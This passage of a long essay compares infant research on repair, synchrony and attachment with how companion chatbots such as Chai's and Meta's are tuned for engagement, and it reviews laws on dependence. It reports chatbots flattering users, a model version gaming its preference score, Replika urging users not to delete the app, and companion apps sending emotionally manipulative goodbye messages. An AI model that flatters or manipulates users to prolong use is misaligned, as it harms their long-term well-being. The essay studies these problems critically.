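In their later study, Müller and colleagues asked whether repair also predicts attachment. They followed 58 mother-infant pairs; 22 of the mothers had an anxiety disorder. At three to eight months, they timed how long each pair took to reach its first positive match after a still face. At 12 to 24 months, they put the children through the Strange Situation, a standard test in which a caregiver repeatedly leaves a small child and returns, and attachment is judged mainly by the child's behaviour at the reunions. Slower repair in infancy predicted insecure attachment. At any given moment in the reunion after the still face, pairs whose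 infants later proved insecure were 48% less likely to reach their first match. The mother's anxiety disorder also raised the risk of insecure attachment more than fivefold.

They also measured cortisol in 39 of the children at age five or six, and those who had been insecurely attached reacted more strongly during free play. Together, the two findings do not show that slow repair in infancy leads to a more reactive stress system at school age, because the second finding concerns attachment rather than repair, and 39 children are too few to support a conclusion that depends on several steps.

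It is unclear whether Müller and colleagues were the first to investigate the link with attachment. The team, which included Tronick, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had done so. But Beebe, Jaffe and colleagues had already written in *The origins of 12-month attachment* (2010) that Tronick found in 1989 that infants who experienced more repairs were more likely to be securely attached. If both statements are right, the earlier evidence must have been slight.

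The research on repair is more limited than its reputation suggests. Provenzi and colleagues found only four studies that measured it, all in laboratories with the still-face procedure. Two used the rate of repair and two used the time to repair. Many of the researchers have also published together, so there has been little independent checking. The findings are consistent across heart regulation, cortisol, maternal depression and attachment, which would be unlikely if the measure were random. Still, this is modest support for a measure that might be applied to adults and chatbots.

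### Whether matching matters in its own right

The recordings from the 974 pairs suggest that the match itself does some good, although some versions of the theory seem to credit only the repair. Abney and colleagues tracked the infants' vagal tone second by second and compared each stretch of play with a randomly chosen stretch from the same infant and episode. Vagal tone was higher when mother and baby were positive together, but the researchers found no such rise when only one of them was.

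In play, the infants' vagal tone was already raised 10 seconds before the shared positive moment began and stayed raised until 7 seconds after, so the shared moment can't be the whole cause. Abney and colleagues suggest that the mother's smiles may help settle the baby, and that a settled baby may in turn be readier to join in. They describe their analyses as exploratory, and the infants were at risk because of prenatal drug exposure or social disadvantage. Moments when only the baby was positive were also rare, which makes an effect there harder to detect.

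This weakens any simple claim that total time does not matter. Two minutes with more shared smiling may well be better for a baby than two minutes with less, and a count of repairs would miss that. The example of the two pairs is a reason to measure repair as well as total time.

### The midrange finding

Studies of attachment provide the main evidence that closer coordination between a mother and baby isn't always better for the child. Many infant researchers once assumed it was, much as most companies that track engagement prefer more of it.

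Researchers sort infants in the Strange Situation into secure and insecure groups. Avoidant infants turn their attention away from the mother and towards their surroundings. Resistant infants demand comfort but are not easily soothed by it. Disorganised infants show no coherent way of turning to the caregiver.

Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) recorded the voices of 88 infants at four months, at home and in a laboratory, with their mothers and with a stranger. They also recorded the mothers talking to the stranger, for a total of 410 recordings. A computer ignored what anyone said and sorted each moment into one of four states: both silent, only the first partner vocalising, only the second, or both at once. Whoever vocalised alone held the turn, so the same rules covered babbling and adult speech. Jaffe and colleagues then calculated how well each partner's timing predicted the other's,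 after allowing for the own rhythm of the partner being predicted.

Infants with mid-range vocal coordination at four months were the most likely to be securely attached at twelve months. According to Auerbach's (2004) review of the work, very tight coordination between mother and infant predicted disorganised attachment, while infants who coordinated little with the stranger tended to develop avoidant attachment, another form of insecure attachment. In Science News' *Babies may thrive on wordless conversation*, Jaffe said that more vocal coordination "is not necessarily better".

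The researchers interpret very tight coordination as vigilance. They suggest that a baby who finds its partner hard to predict watches and times every move, which makes the exchange a little more predictable. They interpret very loose coordination as withdrawal, and moderate coordination as leaving room for either partner to try something new. Consistent with this interpretation, pairs coordinated more tightly when the infant was with a stranger in an unfamiliar laboratory than when it was at home with its mother.

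Tight coordination with the stranger in the laboratory predicted the highest scores on a test of mental development at twelve months, so the best amount of coordination depends on the outcome. Coordination with a stranger also predicted the infant's attachment to its mother just as well as coordination with the mother did. The measure must therefore reflect something the infant brings to any partner, not only the quality of one relationship.

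Auerbach admired the study but worried that it used many significance tests without correcting for the resulting false positives. Jaffe and colleagues had said that the work was exploratory and that they had specified most of their hypotheses beforehand, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In 2010, Beebe and colleagues tested the midrange idea again, this time by filming 84 pairs. They coded gaze, facial and vocal expression, touch and posture every second at four months, and tested attachment at twelve months. The results supported the idea only in part. Insecure attachment went with higher contingency than in secure pairs in some cases and lower contingency in others, depending on the partner and the channel. There were too few avoidant infants to test. The mother's adjustment to the infant, which is the main factor in most theories, had the fewest links with attachment of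 all the contingency measures.

A single overall score would mislead for the infants who were later classified as resistant. At four months they followed their mother's face more closely than secure infants did, but they no longer responded with their own faces to her touch, which was often intrusive, and they tended to dodge as she leaned in. Because they were above the secure range in one channel and below it in another, an average of the two could have placed them within it. Mothers of infants later classified as disorganised adjusted less to their infants, who were often intensely distressed.

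Other studies also link moderate coordination to better outcomes, but they disagree about the extremes. Hane, Feldstein and Dernetz found that the most sensitive of 35 mothers were moderate in how closely they coordinated speech that overlapped with the baby's sounds without interrupting them. Beebe and colleagues describe a study by Malatesta and colleagues in which mothers of infants later classified as secure showed moderate contingency in their facial expressions, and mothers of infants later classified as avoidant showed more. In the vocal study, avoidance went with too little coordination. These findings don't flatly contradict each other because the measures differ, but nobody can yet say in general what too much coordination leads to.

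Experiments with mirrors offer some indirect support. For their first two or three months, infants prefer their own reflection, which moves exactly as they do, but after that they prefer their mother's, which responds well but imperfectly. György Gergely and his colleagues, who did much of this work, found that six-month-olds who were later classified as having disorganised attachment spent more time than secure infants testing their own movements in the mirror. Older infants normally seem to prefer a partner who responds to them without copying them exactly.

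Other evidence supports the older view. Isabella and Belsky, in *Interactional synchrony and the origins of infant-mother attachment* (1991), reported that pairs developing secure relationships had disproportionately synchronous exchanges, while pairs developing insecure ones had disproportionately asynchronous exchanges. The study was a replication of earlier work, and all its predictions held. Provenzi and colleagues also cite a review which concluded that synchrony is higher between healthy, familiar partners and is associated with better outcomes for the child. Some of the conflict may come from definitions. If coders call exchanges "synchronous" only when they are going well, more synchrony is unlikely to be a bad sign, whereas a computer that measures only timing can score a wary baby as high as a contented one.

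If the midrange finding is even partly right, tests of an engagement metric need to check for a curve. When outcomes are best in the middle and fall off equally on either side, the linear correlation between the metric and the outcome is zero, and a researcher who checks only whether more is better will conclude that the metric is irrelevant. A company that keeps pushing the metric up will see improvement at first and harm later. An experiment that looks for such a curve by varying a chatbot's warmth, for instance, needs at least three levels of warmth.

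### When synchrony and regulation come apart

Several studies link higher synchrony to mothers who are struggling. Lotzin, Romer and colleagues (2015), in *Gaze Synchrony between Mothers with Mood Disorders and Their Infants*, filmed 68 mothers with mood disorders and their four- to nine-month-old infants. Mothers who had more difficulty managing their own emotions looked at and away from their babies in closer synchrony with them. *Development of Interactional Synchrony* describes two further studies. One found the same pattern for facial expression, but it used the same 68 pairs, so it is not independent evidence. The other studied 72 French pairs and found that, when infants were under stress, the mother's difficulties were associated with more anxiety, which was in turn associated with higher synchrony of gaze, voice and movement.

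These results fit the idea that an anxious mother is vigilant and may watch her baby so closely that she tracks every glance. But all three results are correlations, and a fretful baby could produce the same pattern by making its mother both anxious and watchful.

A 2025 study by Somers, Rinne and colleagues in the *Journal of Family Psychology*, described in Simply Psychology's *Mother-Infant Synchrony*, poses a more direct challenge. They put 77 mothers and infants through the still-face procedure and measured how far each partner's positive expressions followed the other's. This synchrony became more mutual in the reunion, mainly because mothers followed their infants' lead more than before. In the usual account, this renewed coordination calms the baby.

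The data did not support that. Neither the rise in synchrony nor its overall level during the reunion predicted how quickly or fully the infants recovered from their distress. The rise was also no larger when infants had been more upset. Somers and colleagues conclude that synchrony and emotion regulation are separate processes, and they speculate that very tight coordination might even interfere with a baby's attempts to settle itself.

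A null result from 77 pairs can't exclude a modest link. The study also compared synchrony in positive expression with recovery from negative emotion, and a baby may calm down well before it is ready to smile. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who would use synchrony as a measure of comfort, because a mother who gets her baby to smile in time with her may not have soothed it any faster. The study has little bearing on the evidence about time to repair, because it measured how closely the partners followed each other rather than how long they stayed out of sync.

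## How companion chatbots are tuned to engagement

Infant researchers check a measure such as time to repair against a separate outcome, such as whether the child is securely attached a year later. The companies that have published how they tune companion chatbots mostly check one measure of use against another, so they can fully meet their goals without finding out whether their users' reliance is healthy.

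Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tuned its chatbot. The steps are simple, and Meta has since used several of them on a much larger scale. The system itself is now mostly of historical interest, and its language model, GPT-J, was small even then.

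### Chai's measures of engagement

Irvine and colleagues assume that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. Their main measure is mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session:

mean conversation length = user messages in all sessions ÷ number of sessions

Three sessions of 10, 20 and 60 messages have a mean length of 30. A few very long sessions can raise the mean a lot, even if the typical session stays the same length.

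The app also has a button that replaces the chatbot's last reply with a new one. The retry rate is the share of replies that users replaced in this way at least once:

retry rate = replies replaced at least once ÷ all replies

Pressing the button is a fairly plain sign of dissatisfaction, so a lower rate is better.

For retention, the team looks at the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation:

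day-30 retention = new users who chat on day 30 ÷ all new users in the group

Irvine and colleagues say that companies often aim for retention as their overall metric. Retention is slow and expensive to measure because each test has to keep the same people on the same chatbot for a month. So they used conversation length for most experiments and measured retention only for the most promising versions.

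### From past conversations to the next reply

The team first fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then needed millions of replies labeled as engaging or unengaging. Paying people to label them would have cost too much, so they based the labels on what users did next.

Their rule labels the last K replies in each conversation as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging, where K is a small number. If K is 1, a reply counts as engaging whenever the user wrote anything after it. K = 2 worked best in their tests. With that setting, the first 38 replies in a 40-reply conversation count as engaging.

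Chai used these labels to train a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores the chatbot's replies. Given the recent conversation and a possible next reply, it estimates the probability that the reply would earn the "engaging" label. Chai had 50 million partial conversations to draw on, and the reward model worked better when it was trained on more of them.

The last step is best-of-N selection. The chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the reply with the highest score. For example, if a user writes that work was awful and four drafts score 0.71, 0.64, 0.83 and 0.58, the user sees only the third. Conversations were about 14% longer with sixteen drafts than with four, but each extra draft adds to computing costs, so the team kept to four.

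The labelling rule counts the reply that left the nurse calm enough to go to bed as a failure, because it was the last of the evening. The student meant to stop after ten messages, but the rule counts almost every reply that kept him there for the next thirty as a success.

### What Chai's live tests found

Chai tested its reward models on real users, assigning some to the plain chatbot and others to one with a reward model. The most informative test ran for thirty days and used three reward models. One predicted whether the user would keep writing, another whether the user would leave the retry button alone, and the third whether both would happen. The changes below are relative to the plain chatbot.

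| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, probably because people come back to a chatbot that seldom annoys them, whether or not each visit is long. Results from the star ratings that Chai collects for some replies fit this explanation. Training a reward model to avoid the worst-rated replies lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while training it to seek the top rating made no clear difference.

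The paper's abstract reports gains from two different tests, conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% better, as though the first had produced the second. In the test with the 30.3% retention gain, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The gains are also relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users had previously been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13. The paper is visibly a draft, with an X in place of a few results, but it reports the thirty-day test in full.

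A year later, Chai's researchers wrote in *Blending Is All You Need* that retention may not align perfectly with "the metrics that are of true interest" (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). To address this, they added another engagement metric, based on the time users spend chatting, reasoning that good conversations hold people for longer.

### How Meta tunes its characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how the company improved the model behind these characters through 15 versions, eight of which it released after the public launch in July 2024. They started from Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, and their stated goal was to increase the breadth and depth of engagement.

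Breadth is about how regularly people use the characters. For each user, the team takes the share of periods in a test week in which the person was active, and then averages this share over everyone in the group. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. Depth is about how much the active users do:

depth = total engagement of active users ÷ number of active users

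Nie and colleagues describe the total only as an aggregate measure of engagement, so it could be messages, minutes or something else. Depth can rise without anyone using the chatbot more. Suppose four users send 10, 10, 40 and 40 messages a week, an average of 25. If a new version drives away the two light users, the average rises to 40, a 60% increase in depth. Breadth would fall, so it makes sense to read the two measures together.

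A company cannot train a model on breadth or depth directly, because no formula connects a small change in the model's internal settings to whether someone opens Instagram next Thursday. Meta therefore trains stand-ins. The main one is a preference model. Paid annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and choose the more engaging one, and the preference model learns to give each reply a score, r, that fits their choices:

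probability that annotators prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

Other models predict what real users will do. One estimates the probability that the user writes again within ten minutes of a reply, which is Chai's rule with K = 1 and a time limit. Others predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or a heart. In each round, Meta's team takes recent conversations, generates several replies to each, and keeps the best ones as training examples. The preference model and the predictions of continued writing and thumbs-up help rank the replies. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot further towards replies that the preference model scores highly. This training changes the chatbot itself, while Chai's method only changed which draft the user saw.

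Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement in week-long tests against the version then in use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the increase came from new features rather than better conversation. For example, letting the characters send unprompted pictures contributed to a 2.1% gain in breadth in one version.

The twelfth version hardly changed breadth and reduced depth by 2.9%, although the preference model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time. The chatbot had learned to score well without becoming more engaging, and it used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They also keep the predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when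 flattery is common, so a chatbot trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to flatter.

Meta also uses automatic classifiers to block unsafe messages and replies, has people review doubtful characters, and requires each new version to pass a round of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The team tracks preachiness, needless refusals and failures to stay in character, but none of the metrics that Nie and colleagues list measures dependence. Their warning about high scores concerns only versions that score well and then fail to increase engagement. A version that increased engagement by making people dependent would look like a success, and a week is too short for much dependence to develop.

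### Why identical logs get identical scores

The nurse and the student have the same record of use, so no engagement metric calculated from that record can separate them, whether it is a limit on the number of messages or something more elaborate. A longer record doesn't help if the two remain the same. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that different situations produce the same data, so the data can't be used to tell which one holds.

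Real usage records are seldom identical, and small differences between them might be informative. Dependent users might write more often at three in the morning, for example, but so might people who work nights. To find out what the pattern means, a company would have to measure dependence separately in some of its users and compare the results with their usage records.

The reward models also use the text of the conversations, which is a richer source. The nurse and the student write about different things, so their replies may get different scores, but those scores estimate how likely a user is to keep writing or which reply annotators would find more engaging. A reward model trained on Chai's labels isn't trained to distinguish a user who continues because it helps from one who continues because he can't stop. Meta's annotators see the conversation and the character's description, but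 they don't see that the student has let friendships lapse.

### A model of people who stay longer than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a social media company that sincerely wants to please its users but can observe only what they do. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

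In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, which here means each exchange with the chatbot, there is a probability p that the impulsive side simply carries on. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the deliberate side decides. It still wants more with probability q after each exchange, and once it has had enough, further exchanges are worth nothing to it. An exchange that the person wants is worth v, and the same time spent on something else would be worth W. On average:

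length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the exchanges the person wants, and the second covers those after they would rather have stopped. For the nurse and the student, let v be 5 and W be 1. For the nurse, q is 0.975 and p is zero. For the student, q is 0.9 and p is 30/31, or about 0.97.

| | Nurse | Student |
|---|---|---|
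| Exchanges wanted | 40 | 10 |
| Exchanges after wanting to stop | 0 | 30 |
| Conversation length | 40 | 40 |
| Net benefit | 160 | 10 |

The nurse gains 4 units of benefit from each of 40 exchanges, for a total of 160. The student gains 4 from each of the first 10 exchanges but loses 1 on each of the next 30, for a total of 10. Their conversations are equally long on average, but the nurse benefits sixteen times as much. In the model, one person's session lengths would vary more from evening to evening than the other's, but a company could interpret that difference only if it already trusted the model.

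If the company now makes the chatbot more moreish and changes nothing else, the student's conversations grow from 40 exchanges towards 50. At 50 his net benefit is zero, and beyond that he gives up the chatbot. The company sees steady growth and then a sudden departure. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. If the company had instead made each exchange more valuable and interesting, engagement and benefit would have risen together. Early on, nobody can tell from conversation lengths alone which kind of change the company has made.

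Maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. But a company has to know beforehand that its content meets these conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. The most direct is to ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they do spend. The student would say ten exchanges, but the records would show forty. A company can also insert a break and see who leaves, because a break gives people a chance to decide deliberately. The nurse would carry on after it, and the student might stop. Like the still-face experiment, this test relies on an interruption. But someone with a strong enough compulsion would also carry on, just as the nurse would, so the test is most likely to miss the people with the worst problem.

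### The companies' best case

The strongest defence of engagement metrics is that people return to what helps them. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success and adds that less time is often a sign the product worked. But the company still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

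The model gives this argument some support. In it, users decide deliberately whether to open the app, knowing from experience that they will stay longer than they intend. Someone who keeps returning must therefore be getting at least some net benefit, as the student is. This makes retention a better signal of benefit than conversation length. Chai's tests are consistent with that, since avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention more than prolonging conversations did.

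However, the argument depends on people deciding calmly whether to open the app, and compulsive use is a problem partly because they don't. Someone who reaches for the phone before thinking about it adds to retention without having judged the visit worthwhile.

Net benefit also depends on what else the person could be doing. Suppose the student's friendships lapse and the value of his time away from the chatbot, W, falls from 1 to 0.5. His gain from the ten exchanges he wants rises to 45, his loss on the other thirty falls to 15, and his net benefit triples from 10 to 30. The chatbot has not improved and his usage is the same, so the increase comes entirely from his having less to do elsewhere that he values. Kleinberg and colleagues treat W as given, so their model cannot capture a chatbot that lowers it.

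For other users, W was low before they started using a chatbot. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some through diaries and later interviews. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost or lost touch with friends after moving. Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of other support. For these people, frequent visits could be a sensible response to a bad situation, and taking the chatbot away could leave them worse off.

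The participants also described becoming dependent, and some kept using the chatbot despite worrying about it. The study can't show how common this is, because all its participants already relied on chatbots in this way. Still, given these accounts, return visits suggest only that the chatbot is better than whatever else the person has at that moment, which may be very little.

### Social reward hacking

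Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users know what they want and that the company misreads it. A chatbot may also change what users want. In AI safety research, reward hacking means that a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to relationships in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They define social reward hacking as an AI's use of social and relational cues to "shape user preferences and perceptions" to get short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

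Flattery is their simplest example. A user who enjoys agreement rates the reply highly, and training then makes the chatbot agree more. They also cite a report that chatbots on Replika, a companion app, urged users not to delete the app. Messages that delay a user's goodbye would also fit the definition if they harm the user in the long run.

Best-of-N selection favours replies that make the user write again, which might contain a thoughtful question, a better joke, a cliffhanger or a hint that the character will be lonely. Neither the company nor the chatbot has to intend any of this.

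Social reward hacking would also undermine the remedy of asking people how long they want to stay. Suppose that after a year of warm replies the student sincerely wants forty exchanges an evening. In the model, his q has risen from 0.9 to 0.975, and his answers now match the nurse's. A survey would show no unwanted use, even though he still avoids his friends and can't answer an email alone.

But the idea of social reward hacking is hard to apply. Friends, teachers and novels also change what people want, usually without harming them, and Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate changes in preference are difficult to separate from undue influence. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and its examples show that the problem is possible, not how often it occurs. To show that a chatbot was hacking social rewards, a researcher would need evidence of long-term harm as well as of the cues and the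 longer conversations.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It listed emotional over-reliance among the possible dangers.

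OpenAI's explanation resembles Meta's worry about thumbs-ups. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that the GPT-4o update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In another passage, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

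*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, but that positive results from tests with users persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. OpenAI therefore gave short-term measures more weight than a human judgement that was correct. It called its explanation an early assessment and thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only partly to blame.

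### Measures of reliance

OpenAI has since begun to look for reliance more directly. In August 2025, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company introduced break reminders for long sessions and said it was working with physicians on ways to evaluate longer conversations.

That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It described concerning reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to Nguyen and colleagues' definition. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users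 it reported at the time.

Unlike engagement metrics, these tests use what people write. But they mainly assess whether the chatbot replies well to someone who shows signs of reliance, for instance by encouraging them to keep up with friends. They do not track whether the reply helped. They also depend on the signs being visible in the text. If the student never tells the chatbot that he has stopped seeing his friends, nothing in his forty ordinary messages a night would indicate a problem.

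A company could also drop engagement from training. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion model using one reward model for empathy and another for how human its replies sound. The empathy model rewards a reply only if it fits what the particular user seems to want better than a reference answer does. This approach removes the direct incentive to prolong conversations, but it does not measure dependence either, and a more empathetic, human-sounding companion might be easier to depend on.

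### What laws require

American laws on companion chatbots have so far focused on suicide, deception and children. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts, and it requires chatbots to suggest a break at least every three hours to users the company knows are minors.

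An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. The law as passed will require annual reports on suicidal thoughts and referrals to crisis services, starting in July 2027, but it does not require companies to measure dependence.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that explicitly address dependence. The rules would forbid companies to make inducing dependence a design goal. Companies would have to assess how dependent their users are, intervene when they find signs of addiction, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The assessments could cover the student if the company had a valid way to measure dependence. Neither he nor the nurse would get a reminder in any of the three jurisdictions, because each chats for only an hour an evening.

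## Where a chatbot differs from a caregiver, and which infant measures still apply

China's draft rules would require companies to assess how dependent their users are, which they could not do from usage records alone. Measures from infant research might help, but researchers designed them for a parent and a baby in the same room. A chatbot differs from a parent in at least eight ways. Some of these differences make an infant measure unusable, and others only change what a score means.

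### Availability, needs and fatigue

The most obvious difference is that a chatbot answers at any hour. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research by Karen Shen and colleagues that links addictive use to chatbots granting almost any request instantly and with little effort. Parents sleep, cook and look after other children, so even a well-loved baby sometimes has to wait, and an observer can see how it copes. The student may go months without having to wait for his chatbot, so a researcher who wants to see how he copes has to arrange a break or wait for an outage.

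A baby's reliance on its parents also shrinks on a rough timetable. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), an openly speculative analysis, lists the lack of a natural endpoint as one of four traits that could harm users. This trait complicates measurement because nobody knows how much an adult should need a chatbot after three months or three years, whereas psychologists know roughly how much a child should need a parent at a given age.

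Mutual regulation depends on the baby affecting the parent's emotional state too. A tired mother, for example, may cheer up when her baby smiles. No one has shown that a user steadies an emotional state in a chatbot. Researchers could still measure contingency in both directions, since that requires only two streams of behaviour, but they couldn't use the chatbot's stream to infer an emotional state. They can therefore study only the user's half of mutual regulation.

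In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant extend this difference into a much broader objection, arguing that care requires shared vulnerability, so an entity that cannot suffer or die cannot care about anyone. They may be right about care, but their argument does not show whether a user ends up calmer or more capable. Researchers who code films of mothers and infants score what the mother does, regardless of what she feels, and they could score a chatbot's messages the same way. Some people are drawn to a chatbot because it does not tire. According to *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, users who have experienced emotional neglect can find that reliability restorative.

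Many companion chatbots act as if they had needs. In a working paper of May 2026, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that this leads users to look after them as well as become attached to them. Users can come to feel responsible for the chatbot's feelings. Babies do not stay with their mothers out of concern for them, so infant coding schemes have no category for this behaviour. An observer using one might mistake a user's attempt to comfort the chatbot for a search for comfort.

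### Deleted mismatches and breaks made by a company

Suppose the nurse tells the chatbot that a patient she liked has died, and it replies with a cheerful question about her weekend. She could write that she isn't in the mood, and the chatbot might apologise and ask about the patient. If the app has a retry button, she could instead press it until she gets a kinder reply. Both methods can turn the mismatch into a match, but the button is faster.

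But the button deletes the mismatch instead of repairing it. She doesn't have to explain what she wanted, and the conversation keeps no record of her objection, so the chatbot can't take it into account in later replies. A researcher who measured only time to repair would score the deletion as the better recovery. Best-of-N selection removes other mismatches before the user sees them, because the app generates several drafts and shows only one.

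We don't know whether this harms adults. Someone who argues and makes up with people every day can probably do without the practice. Missing it may matter more to someone who talks to hardly anyone besides the chatbot.

Longer breaks in contact usually come from the company rather than the chatbot. In the still-face experiment, the same mother stops responding and then resumes, and she can comfort the baby when she does. After an outage, a chatbot may just continue from the last message. After an update, the character may write quite differently, so the user is partly reuniting with a new partner.

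The relationship can also end because of the company's finances. Character.AI, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and was seeking to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer for the consumer platform, including its AI models, at a bid of over $32 million. The chief executive said the platform would keep running. If the buyer had chosen to close it, users would have lost their companions for reasons unrelated to their conversations.

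A mother's frequent withdrawal is part of the relationship that psychologists want to understand, but a server failure is not evidence of how well a chatbot responds. This difference weakens the comparison. But an outage affects people who are doing well and people who are doing badly at the same time, which makes the two groups easier to compare.

### Whom the chatbot adjusts to, and who gains

A mother adjusts to one baby and can use what she learns one day on the next. A chatbot adjusts on two timescales. Within a conversation, each reply depends on what the user has just written. Between versions, the company may retrain the model on pooled records from many users. Some chatbots also keep notes about a person between conversations, but retraining can still change the chatbot in ways unrelated to that person. *Tool or Companion?* lists behavioural data and model retraining among the ways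 chatbots may affect users psychologically, along with simulated empathy and excessive validation.

Suppose a character sometimes tells users that it will miss them. Of every hundred users, ninety log off, and ten find it hard to leave and write twenty more messages each. That adds two messages to the average conversation, so a company that trains on conversation length will favour the line, and all hundred users will see it more often. The contingency equation from infant research, applied to any one of these conversations, would not detect this change, because it accounts only for the previous second or turn.

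The company behind a chatbot gains when users come back, while parents generally hope their child will one day manage without them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that many apps replied with emotionally manipulative messages, which increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

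The contrast has exceptions, since some parents like being needed and a company may decide that dependent users are bad for its reputation. But a company can train its chatbot to improve almost any score it can compute, whereas mothers don't practise to improve their scores on a psychologist's coding sheet. Every measure borrowed from infant research therefore risks becoming unreliable when applied to chatbots.

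### Text, and an adult who writes it

Infant researchers code faces, gaze, voices and touch, and a text conversation contains none of these. In *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a systematic review covering mental healthcare, 17 of the 27 studies reported that chatbots could not detect nonverbal cues. If a user types "fine" while crying and the chatbot replies cheerfully, the two will seem well matched.

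Timing is no more reliable, because a long pause before a user's message may mean that the last reply hurt or that the user was busy with something else. The chatbot's pauses depend on the servers or on a designer's choice, and Scientific American reports that companion apps use random delays to keep people hooked. The vocal timing measures that predicted attachment in infants therefore have no valid equivalent in text. Voice conversations would solve this problem only for the user's timing.

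Adults make up for some of this by explaining themselves. A message such as "that's not what I meant" is clearer evidence of a mismatch than a baby turning its head, which may only mean the baby is tired.

Adults can also already regulate their own emotions to some extent, so a researcher needs to know what a person could do before using the chatbot. Two user reviews quoted in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* show why. One user wrote that having help within reach "helped me realized the tools were also my own". Another was glad to be able to check in 20 times a day without overburdening friends or family. The first user seems to have gained skills that would last without the app. The second may be managing a difficult illness sensibly or may have stopped turning to other people, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the number of check-ins.

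### Whether attachment theory applies

Attachment theory distinguishes an attachment figure from merely pleasant company by four signs: people want to stay close to it, turn to it when distressed (a safe haven), gain confidence from it to explore (a secure base), and feel upset when separated from it. De Freitas argues that people show all four with companion chatbots. He calls these chatbots "hyper attachment objects" because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection, and, unlike a celebrity or a treasured possession, they reply.

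The HBS AI Institute describes some of his evidence. In a study of 14 users of the companion app Replika, people made conversations with it a regular part of their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another study, Replika users rated their companion closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships.

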